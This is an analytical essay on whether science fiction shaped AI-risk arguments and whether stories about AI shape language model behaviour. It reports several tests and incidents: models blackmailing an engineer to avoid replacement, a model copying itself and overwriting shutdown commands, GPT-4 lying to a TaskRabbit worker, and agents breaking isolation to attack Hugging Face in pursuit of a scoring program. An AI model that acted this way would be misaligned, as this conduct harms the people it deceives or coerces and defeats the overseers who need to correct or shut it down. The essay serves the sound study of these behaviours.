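Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. In *Interview with Nate Soares*, he told Raskin that science fiction was "not a big part of my personality". He had seen *The Terminator* but was never much of a film-goer. Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* influenced him when he was about 11, because it showed children his age with skills and initiative. He was bored at school and liked the idea of a boy going to a space station to save the planet.

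Soares also calls *A Fire Upon the Deep* one of his favourite books. In it, researchers exploring an ancient archive release a hostile superhuman mind. Of the books these founders name, it is the closest to the danger they warn about. Soares does not claim that the novel persuaded him, and he defended the conclusions of his own book with arguments about AI when Raskin asked about them. But the novel probably made the subject feel at least somewhat familiar to him.

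Several heads of AI companies mention Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vast machine minds look after a rich and peaceful civilisation. Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, has recommended them as a picture of life after advanced AI. Elon Musk named landing vessels for his rockets after Banks's starships. Big Think interprets the names as a tribute to the books for helping to interest him in space. The novels are an unlikely source of fears about machine takeover, since most of the Culture's citizens are happy to have machines in charge.

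In August 2014, Musk warned on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others at the end of that year, called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Altman does use fiction in public, but for other purposes. In May 2024, he advertised a talking version of ChatGPT by posting the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system.

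Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the title of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* from a poem by Richard Brautigan. He refers to an Iain M. Banks novel near the end, but he also warns against "sci-fi" baggage, because a futuristic tone can lead readers to take the subject less seriously.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks led to today's systems, became publicly alarmed only in 2023, and both gave technical reasons. Bengio pointed to ChatGPT, which handled language much better than he had expected so soon. Hinton was struck by how well large models worked and by the ability of many copies of one network to share what each has learned. Turing had given a similar reason in 1951 for expecting machines to overtake humans. But Fisher and Severini note that Hinton has also said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in disposition than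 in technical judgement, and has called himself "mildly depressed". If he is right, technical results and books don't fully explain why some experts are afraid and others are not.

These accounts may all understate the influence of fiction. People who want governments to act have a reason to mention a theorem or a test result before a favourite novel. They may also forget the novel's influence, because a novel can make an idea feel possible years before an argument makes it convincing, and the reader will probably remember the argument as the turning point. However, the founders talk openly about novels when interviewers ask, and the ones they choose are mostly about subjects other than AI risk.

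### What their texts do with fiction

The table gives examples of the stories and invented cases in six influential texts on AI risk.

| Year | Text | Story or invented case | What the author uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" | *The Matrix* | A mistake to avoid |
| 2008 | Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives" | A robot that plays chess | Illustration |
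| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Sparrows who want an owl; Asimov's laws | Illustration; a method that would fail |
| 2016 | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | A cleaning robot | Illustration |
| 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | King Midas; *Erewhon*; Hollywood films | Illustration; an early argument; a mistake to avoid |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An imagined takeover | Illustration |

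None of these authors presents a story as evidence that machines will be dangerous. Yudkowsky criticises *The Matrix* because Agent Smith, a computer program, shows disgust with a human facial expression, although a machine would have no reason to share human emotions or expressions. Russell objects to films in which machines become conscious and start to hate people, since a machine can be dangerous just by competently pursuing the wrong goal. "Concrete Problems" avoids sounding like fiction the most. Its example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, and the paper argues that researchers can study such accidents without discussing superintelligence.

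Russell's use of *Erewhon* comes closest to an exception. He treats Butler's anti-machine scholar as an early participant in the debate, then asks whether a ban on AI would work. But he is examining the scholar's argument, and his discussion doesn't depend on the events of the novel.

In Bostrom's fable, sparrows decide to raise an owl that will build their nests and protect them from the cat. One of them suggests learning how to tame owls first, and the others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished. It conveys his view that people should learn how to control AI before they build it, but the reasons to think that AI resembles an owl are in the book's chapters.

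The takeover scenario in the 2025 book is more open to the distortion charge. Readers may judge a detailed sequence of events more probable because they can picture it, though each added detail makes that exact sequence less probable. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance. Soares told Raskin that he could "predict the end, but not the path". He compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, who could have foreseen nuclear weapons in 1933 without knowing that the United States would build them by 1945. That is a fair defence of offering one path among many, but the rest of the book then has to justify the confidence in the ending, and a reader gripped by the scenario may not notice whether it does.

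### Two reference lists

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and colleagues said they preferred analysis to storytelling. None of the paper's 26 sources is fiction. One is a 2009 conference paper whose title describes changing AI futurism "from storytelling" to probability distributions, so the Singularity Institute was deliberately moving away from stories.

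The only work by Vinge on the list is his 1993 paper, though Yudkowsky first encountered the idea in *True Names*. Citing the paper was sensible because it makes the fuller argument, and scholars normally cite the best version of a claim rather than the one they read first. As a result, the list doesn't show one of the best-documented links between science fiction publishing and AI safety.

Muehlhauser's timeline came from the same institute two years later. Of the 35 works in its reference list, 12 are fiction, including three by Asimov. The timeline cited fiction because it was meant to record who first had each idea, not because the staff's reading had changed. The 2010 paper was meant to persuade sceptical readers, and citing fiction would have been embarrassing there. A reference list is therefore better evidence of what its author wanted to achieve than of what the author had read.

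Some critics noticed the change of tone at the time. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post by a critic of futurism, quotes a reader's complaint that "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. The post names Yudkowsky as one of these futurists. The reader called the dismissal a "gambit", which implies that the futurists were protecting their image. But Yudkowsky had also argued publicly that stories are bad evidence, and someone who believed that would leave them out regardless of how it affected his image.

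Muehlhauser, the head of the institute, mentioned in the comments on the timeline that he had thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea in the older literature that he had not already met elsewhere. By 2012 he had found none. This fits the view that researchers worked out the ideas for themselves and found the novels afterwards. It also fits the possibility that the ideas had passed from the novels into conversation decades earlier, and that he learned them from people who no longer remembered the source.

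### Twenty researchers and their books

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022) studied the reading of AI researchers more systematically. For *What AI researchers read*, they interviewed 20 practising researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They combined the answers with earlier evidence and identified six areas where literature played a part: the focus of research, choice of career, the formation of communities, communication, ethical thinking, and imagining how society might change.

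*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon 2022), Dillon's own summary of the study, gives mostly modest examples. A researcher on network technology said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a "cooler" interface but had not given them their ideas. Another researcher said that Asimov's robot stories had made her want to work in robotics. One who studies how computers can respond to emotion learned about human behaviour from Agatha Christie, and another found that *Madame Bovary* made them more conscious of ethics. At one research centre, two common rooms are named after Asimov and Banks, which a researcher there took as a sign that she should read them.

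Several interviewees mentioned *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* as stories they had to deal with when talking to the public. Some used them to begin explaining why the science was different. Dillon also concludes that claims of direct influence are rare and often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, though people commonly credit his fiction.

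None of the six areas is the source of a belief that AI is dangerous, though ethical thinking and imagined futures come close. The study is too small to rule out such a source. If one AI researcher in ten first came to worry about AI because of a novel, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 12 per cent of the time, and these 20 were not a random sample. The interviews may also exaggerate the influence of books, because people who agree to discuss their reading will usually try to think of an effect it had. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the work a pilot and ask for larger studies. Willard McCarty, who edits the journal that published it, suggested looking at films and television too, including *Black Mirror*. Most large surveys of AI researchers have asked for predictions instead, so this study remains the most direct evidence about their reading.

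### How far fiction spread the ideas

Yudkowsky has since used fiction himself to reach a wider audience. He told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that nonfiction conveys knowledge while fiction conveys experience. Between 2010 and 2015 he published a very long Harry Potter story online to teach his methods of reasoning, and it brought many readers to the community around his institute. The story is about a boy wizard who thinks like a scientist, so it did more to bring AI risk an audience than to explain the subject.

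Fiction helped spread the idea of the singularity among the founders, most clearly to Yudkowsky, who found it in a library's copy of *True Names*. The record doesn't show that a story convinced any of them that AI would be dangerous. Yudkowsky began to think about extinction during an argument over nanotechnology, Hinton and Bengio cited the performance of real systems, and Musk and Altman recommended a philosophy book whose author dislikes science fiction.

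## AI models trained on stories about AI

Researchers can train one language model on text about dangerous AI and another without it, then compare them. They can't run the same comparison on Yudkowsky to learn whether he would still worry about machines if he had grown up without science fiction. Companies first train language models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of the text comes from the internet, so it includes stories about AI takeovers, reviews of *The Terminator* and papers on AI risk. Further training then turns the model into an assistant.

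According to the imitation hypothesis, a model told that it is an AI and that an engineer is about to switch it off may resist because AIs in its training text usually do. This would make resistance weaker evidence for theories such as Omohundro's, which predict it whether or not a model has learned from such stories. For example, a reader might give such a theory a 50 per cent chance of being true, and expect a test to show resistance 80 per cent of the time if it is. If there would be only a 5 per cent chance of resistance under a false theory, seeing it should raise the reader's confidence to 94 per cent. But if imitation would produce resistance 60 per cent of the time even when the theory is false, the reader's confidence should rise only to 57 per cent.

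The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is sceptical that machines have survival instincts, but she told Quanta Magazine that a model with access to your bank account could cause a catastrophe even if it was "just role-playing".

### The blackmail tests

The best-known tests of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes the company's description of the first version, which it published with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to invented emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

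Anthropic then tested 16 models, including some from other companies. VentureBeat and Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that leading models resorted to blackmail at rates between 65 and 96 per cent. Researchers designed the test scenarios to elicit blackmail, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

In one version, the model's goal was to serve American interests. A typical model that chose blackmail wrote that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, applied to a different goal. But a model could have learned that argument from the internet, just as it could have learned the plot of *2001*.

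A model's written reasoning may also leave out what actually influenced its answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. The models often switched to the suggested answer, but their reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

### Anthropic's explanation

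A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's account of the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training. Almost all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chat, without tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI. The researchers suggest that it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that its expectations "most likely" came from science fiction.

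Anthropic was more definite on X, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" for Claude's blackmail behavior, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

Two of the experiments support this account. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The model had the same reasons to misbehave under either name, so the difference seems to have depended on which character it was playing.

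In the other experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This shows that stories can reduce blackmail, but not that stories caused it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Another remedy, which contained no stories about AI, was a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on them almost eliminated misbehaviour in three tests, including the blackmail test, where the average rate had been 22 per cent.

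Kutasov and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, which would require removing the science fiction from the training data, pretraining the model again and repeating the blackmail test. Blaming other people's stories is also convenient for a company, although the researchers admit that Anthropic's own safety training was inadequate.

### Pretraining with and without the text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining text across four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL, which made up about 9 per cent of the main pretraining text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra, computer-written documents. One model's extra documents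 showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

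| Pretraining text | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text lowered the rate by 14 and 18 percentage points, which is the best evidence so far that writing about AI affects how models behave. Adding text about misbehaving AI raised the rate by only 6 points on the questions the text covered and made no difference to the others. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the results of 45 and 51 per cent may partly reflect guessing.

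The researchers then trained all four models as assistants in the same way. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had seen extra good examples. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples now did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, in which case removing every frightening story from the training data could be a mistake.

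The experiment cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI. The filter also removed news and technical writing about AI, and the extra documents included research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film summaries. Warnings from safety researchers may therefore have influenced the models as much as fictional AIs such as HAL did. Tice and colleagues call the general problem "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term they credit to Alex Turner, who had earlier helped prove the theorem about power-seeking. By that reasoning, a paper warning that machines will resist shutdown could make models trained on it slightly more likely to resist.

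Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the team did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. The models also only chose between written options, and a model that picks the wrong option might not act on it.

### Who wrote the story?

Some sceptics think the results owe more to researchers' prompts than to any goals the models have. Amanda Gefter makes this case in an essay for Quanta Magazine. Her main example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the visual puzzle websites use to keep out bots. In his version, GPT-4 found a human worker through TaskRabbit, told him it had a vision impairment, and got him to solve the puzzle.

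The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* supports much of Gefter's criticism. Researchers told the model to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card and the false name Mary Brown. One of them operated the web browser for it. When the model planned to pass a captcha to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve captchas.

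But the model was responsible for the lie. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model wrote, "I should make up an excuse for why I cannot solve captchas", and then invented the vision impairment. Gefter does not mention this line, and says the excuse was statistically likely given how much people have written about captchas and poor eyesight. That may explain why the model chose that excuse, but the model still deceived the worker. The false name had already encouraged the model to pass as human, so the episode is better evidence that the model could deceive someone than that it was inclined to.

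Gefter also criticises Geoffrey Hinton for telling a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". She points to tests by Apollo Research in which researchers prompted the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and added, "Nothing else matters." The model then learned from an email that the company planned to replace it and how it could copy itself. Gefter concludes that a human told the chatbot to care about being shut down, which isn't quite right because the instruction was to promote renewable energy. The model still had to connect that goal with staying in operation, as Omohundro's theory predicts, though the prompt and the email helped it a great deal.

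Mitchell objects to the theory itself, saying that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources. But other concerns restrain people, whereas Apollo's prompt told the model to ignore everything else. So her objection is stronger against predictions about ordinary assistants than against this experiment.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, make a more cautious criticism. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. Similarly, an email about an affair may suggest blackmail to a model even if no one mentions it. Summerfield and colleagues ask for fewer anecdotes and for proper control conditions,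 such as versions of a test without the suggestive details, but they do not dismiss the risk.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. OpenAI had not told them to attack the company. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had begun exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

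The agents that took part in the machine swarm's revolt seem to have had mundane motives, even though the event sounds like science fiction. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, examined 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. The written reasoning of 97 of them showed interest in the program that scored the test. About 60 were mainly motivated by understanding or getting access to that program, and roughly 30 more by finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

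Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. They could have got full marks just by submitting the answers.

The investigators listed seven motives, and staying switched on was not one of them. Unlike HAL and the blackmailing models, some agents even ended their own runs early, or gave up their chance of passing, so that others could learn more about the scorer.

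A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the agents for high scores and they learned to pursue scores by whatever means worked. This behaviour can be dangerous even if the agents have no wish to rule or survive. But Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced it. They also used another AI model to classify the motives and had no time to check its work in detail, so the exact figures are uncertain.

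The incident gives some support to instrumental convergence, since 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in credentials or shared computing resources, which are useful for many goals. Stories may have influenced the agents' language, as when they called themselves a "collective" or used the video game term "permadeath". But an agent trained without stories would have had the same reason to investigate the scorer.

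### How to tell imitation from incentives

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing one cause at a time. The table shows the results we would expect if each cause acted alone.

| Change | If the model is imitating stories | If it has learned an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Remove stories about AI from pretraining | Misbehaviour falls | Little change |
| Stop rewarding successful cheating in later training | Little change | Misbehaviour falls |
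| Keep the plot but make misbehaviour useless for the goal | It continues | It stops |
| Keep the incentive but remove the drama | It stops | It continues |

METR has suggested a version of the first test. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of incidents like the one at Hugging Face to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. They would have to remove fiction and technical warnings separately to find out which mattered. The remaining data would still include accounts of human blackmailers, so a model trained without any mention of HAL could imitate one of them.

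Summerfield and colleagues describe an existing test with little drama, in which models working through a series of maths problems received an instruction to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. The test had no affair or villain, so a learned habit of finishing tasks is a good explanation. But shutdown is still a familiar subject in stories about AI, so the result does not rule out imitation.

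The details of the misbehaviour could also help distinguish imitation from behaviour learned through rewards. If a model announces its plan to its victim, as villains do in films, it is probably imitating something, because the announcement makes the plan less likely to work. Exploiting an obscure fault in one particular scoring program is more likely to have been learned from rewards, since no storyteller would have written about that fault.

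Stories about AI and rewards in training may both contribute to the same model's behavior. Suppose that, because of stories, a model tries a trick once in every thousand attempts. If the trick earns a high score, training will make it more common, and removing either the stories or the reward might have prevented the problem. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train models with both, with neither and with each alone.

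Until someone does this, fiction and other writing about AI remain plausible but unproven sources of the blackmail. The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like the result of an incentive, and the investigators' report contains no evidence that the agents got the idea from a story.

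## Whether a fictional origin counts against an idea

A model that learned blackmail from a story is as dangerous to its victim as one that learned it from rewards. The source may matter more when people get a belief from stories, because the belief could be false. If a historian found a letter in which Good admitted taking the intelligence explosion from Campbell's "The Machine", Good's 1965 argument would still have the same premises and the same gap. But a reader who had accepted the conclusion without following the argument would have a reason to reconsider.

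### The critics' case

In his 2019 essay on Wiener, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker places warnings about AI in a tradition of dark prophecy that goes back to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust. He calls the fear of computers that run amok and enslave us "the original sci-fi dystopia". In a remark in the essay's introduction, he describes the human imagination as a "probability-free zone" where people can easily play out disasters.

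In an essay in Prospect, Philip Ball focuses more on whom people believe. He thinks politicians and the public have few ways to question technologists, whose warnings sound plausible partly because everyone knows the old tales. He thinks the real answer to those warnings concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made a similar complaint after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to human existence. They found many bold claims with little support, and they think the subject attracts attention because it offers "a highly emotional and dramatic plot". Their summary describes these concerns as "once confined to science fiction", which is wrong, since Wiener published such concerns in *Science* in 1960. Their introduction is more accurate and mentions expert circles as well as novels.

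Together, the critics suggest a good argument, though none of them makes all of it. Most people met dangerous machines in stories long before they saw any evidence about real ones. Storytellers choose events that will hold an audience, likely or not. People would therefore fear AI even if it were harmless, so their fear is very weak evidence that it is dangerous. Researchers grew up with the same films, so the argument applies to them too.

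The conclusion of this version is only that the fear deserves little trust, not that it is mistaken. It doesn't depend on any particular researcher having copied a particular story. Wilks, a veteran AI researcher, does make a claim of that kind in his lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). He credits Turing and Good with the idea of superintelligence but says science fiction was "a motivation in the revival of the notion" in Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong, and Wilks thinks HAL inspired this idea.

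HAL is a poor match for Bostrom's machine. HAL never grows stronger, has a twin on Earth, and attacks after learning that the astronauts may disconnect it, whereas Bostrom's machine strikes "without warning or provocation". The two share only the general idea of a machine that turns on people. Wilks concedes that Bostrom mentions no science fiction at that point, and Bostrom has said that he dislikes the genre.

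### The critics' other objections

Pinker devotes most of his essay to a different kind of objection, that people confuse intelligence with motivation because evolution gave our species both cleverness and a taste for dominating rivals. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he writes, so a clever machine need not want power.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, but he concludes from it that an intelligent machine need not care about people. Both conclusions follow from that premise. The disagreement is over Omohundro's further claim that a machine with almost any goal would have a use for more resources and a reason to stay switched on.

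Pinker also calls stories about badly chosen goals "self-refuting". He argues that they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't understand a simple request. In the second point, he overlooks his own distinction between knowing and wanting. A machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal it learned in training.

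His first point is stronger, because engineers do test machines. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. But that method requires people to survive the early accidents and correct the fault. Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for anyone to interrupt and whose actions nobody can undo. Knowing who first told the story does not help answer the engineering question of how many real systems will be like that.

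### Causes and reasons

Judging a claim true or false only by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure, so chemists had to test the idea in other ways.

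Philosophers of science distinguish between the "context of discovery", which covers how scientists came to a theory, and the "context of justification", which covers the reasons for accepting it, set out in logical order. According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, Hans Reichenbach introduced these terms in 1938. Wiener's childhood reading belongs to the context of discovery, and Samuel's checkers program belongs to the context of justification.

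An idea from a novel can turn out to be true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), in which "atomic bombs" destroy cities. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A critic who dismissed his later warnings about the bomb as borrowed from Wells would have been wrong, even though the resemblance was real. But Wells also wrote about a time machine and an invisible man, so an idea's appearance in one of his novels isn't evidence for it either.

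Ideas about AI risk are harder to separate from their origins than the structure of benzene, because nobody can run an experiment on a machine that does not exist yet. Researchers can test today's models and check the logic of an argument, but they still have to judge how far the results apply to future machines. Bareis and colleagues say that people can only judge such futures more or less plausible, not prove or disprove them. Stories could easily affect which futures seem plausible.

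### When the origin of a belief matters

*You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a memory that both causes a belief and is a good reason for it. White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. A memory of *The Terminator*, by contrast, can cause someone to believe that machines will attack us without being a reason to believe it.

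A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form in two premises:

1. Something explains why a person holds the belief.
2. That thing is "off track", meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth.

A belief is unjustified if it comes from a process unrelated to whether it is true, as when someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin. This argument would apply to a person's fear of AI if the fear came from films and film-makers chose their plots without regard to how real machines would behave.

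The second premise is easy to accept for most films. The first is much harder to establish, because the off-track cause has to explain the belief so fully that good reasons play no part in it. A story's appearance somewhere in the history of a belief is not enough. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to relativity. Likewise, Yudkowsky might have had another career if his library had not owned *True Names*, but that doesn't undermine everything he later argued.

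Someone may also find good reasons for a belief after coming to hold it. Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might have led Marx to look for sound arguments, which then kept him convinced. Similarly, a film could frighten a student into studying computer science. But the same fear might make the student accept weak arguments, which would then be only rationalisations. One safeguard is to have people who don't share the fear check the arguments. For example, a mathematician who has never seen *The Terminator* can check Turner's theorem about power-seeking.

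Kahane thinks debunking matters most where people have no further reasons to give and must rely on intuition. He is writing about ethics, but this also happens in arguments about AI risk. Turner's theorem, for instance, leaves open whether the goals of trained machines will resemble a random sample of all possible goals. A researcher who thinks they probably will and one who thinks it very unlikely may both be relying largely on a feeling about what machines are like. A lifetime of stories could have shaped that feeling, but would not affect the theorem.

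### What remains without the intuition

A successful debunking argument removes support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence apart from intuition gives a 10 per cent chance that a new technology will escape human control, and that people also have a strong feeling that it will end badly. If people have such a feeling about 60 per cent of dangerous technologies and 20 per cent of safe ones, the feeling is three times as likely when the technology is dangerous.

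Out of 1,000 technologies like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. People would find 60 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the safe ones frightening. So 60 of the 240 frightening technologies would be dangerous, and feeling frightened of a technology should raise a person's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 10 to 25 per cent.

Stories weaken this evidence because they also frighten people about safe technologies. The middle row of the table shows the case where stories frighten half of the people who would otherwise have stayed calm, and the last row shows the case where they frighten everyone.

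| Effect of stories | Fear if dangerous | Fear if safe | Estimate after feeling afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Frighten half of those who would have been calm | 80% | 60% | About 13% |
| Frighten everyone | 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the feeling provides no evidence, so the estimate returns to the 10 per cent that the other evidence supported. It does not fall further, because a story that would have frightened everyone whether or not the technology was dangerous is not evidence of safety. To justify a lower estimate, a critic needs an argument that the technology is safe.

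The critic might reply that the 10 per cent also came from stories. That is a fair challenge to anyone who can't say where their starting figure came from. They would need to work out a new figure, possibly a lower one, from the remaining evidence. But someone who finds an independent argument that is three times as likely to hold up if the danger is real as if it isn't can go back to 25 per cent without relying on the feeling.

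Kahane also notes that debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute. Suppose another person finds the danger so silly that their estimate falls from 10 per cent to just under 4. If it seems silly only because it reminds them of a bad film, they should ignore that reaction and return to 10 per cent.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Yudkowsky, who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, wrote one of the best-known attacks on the use of fiction in this debate. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, report that he had used that phrase in a talk four years earlier.

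Yudkowsky first argues that a novelist cannot say "I don't know" and has to choose one outcome, whereas a forecaster can give several with a probability for each. He shows this with a parody in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

Because a story has to be so specific, it also starts the discussion in the wrong place. Yudkowsky treats the future in *The Matrix* as a claim that would need about 100 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, so the starting odds are about 1 to 10^30. Evidence worth 98 bits would improve them to 1 to 4, and a little more could then settle the matter. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this future, and anyone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step. The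 100-bit figure is only illustrative, but the point holds for any very detailed scenario.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the invasion and the break can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, much as a plot would. A film about AI supplies dozens of such details, though the experiment tested only single sentences.

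Yudkowsky also thinks that people remember a film's events much as they remember history, even though they don't believe the events happened. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but people still object that a very clever AI "led to nuclear war" in the film, as if this had happened in another country. He once did the same thing. When someone cited a weak character in *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence about linking brains to computers, he replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character.

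He relied partly on research into priming, in which a brief glimpse of a word affects later judgements, and other psychologists have since failed to repeat many of the best-known results. His argument doesn't depend on those results, because an invented event is not evidence even if it has no effect on anyone's mind.

Yudkowsky allows one exception. If Vinge chose a detail because he thought it likely, readers can give his opinion some weight, but the events of the novel are no further reason to think the detail likely.

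### What a plot needs

McCarthy complained in 1976 that the needs of a plot had distorted writers' ideas about AI. The table lists five features that make a good story and shows whether the technical arguments depend on them.

| Feature | Why storytellers use it | Do the technical arguments need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Audiences recognise the motive | No, because indifference is enough |
| A single villain | The hero has someone to defeat | Some do: Bostrom expects one dominant system, but Omohundro's argument applies to any number |
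| Humanlike bodies | Actors can play the machines | No, though a machine needs some way to affect the world |
| A moment of awakening | It starts the action | No, because a machine can pursue a goal without being conscious |
| Human victory | It makes a satisfying ending | No, because the warnings concern machines that people cannot correct |

The arguments of Wiener, Omohundro and Turner do not depend on most of these features. The single villain is the main exception. Wilks asks why several superintelligent machines would not cooperate, and anyone who predicts that one of them will take over has to answer that question.

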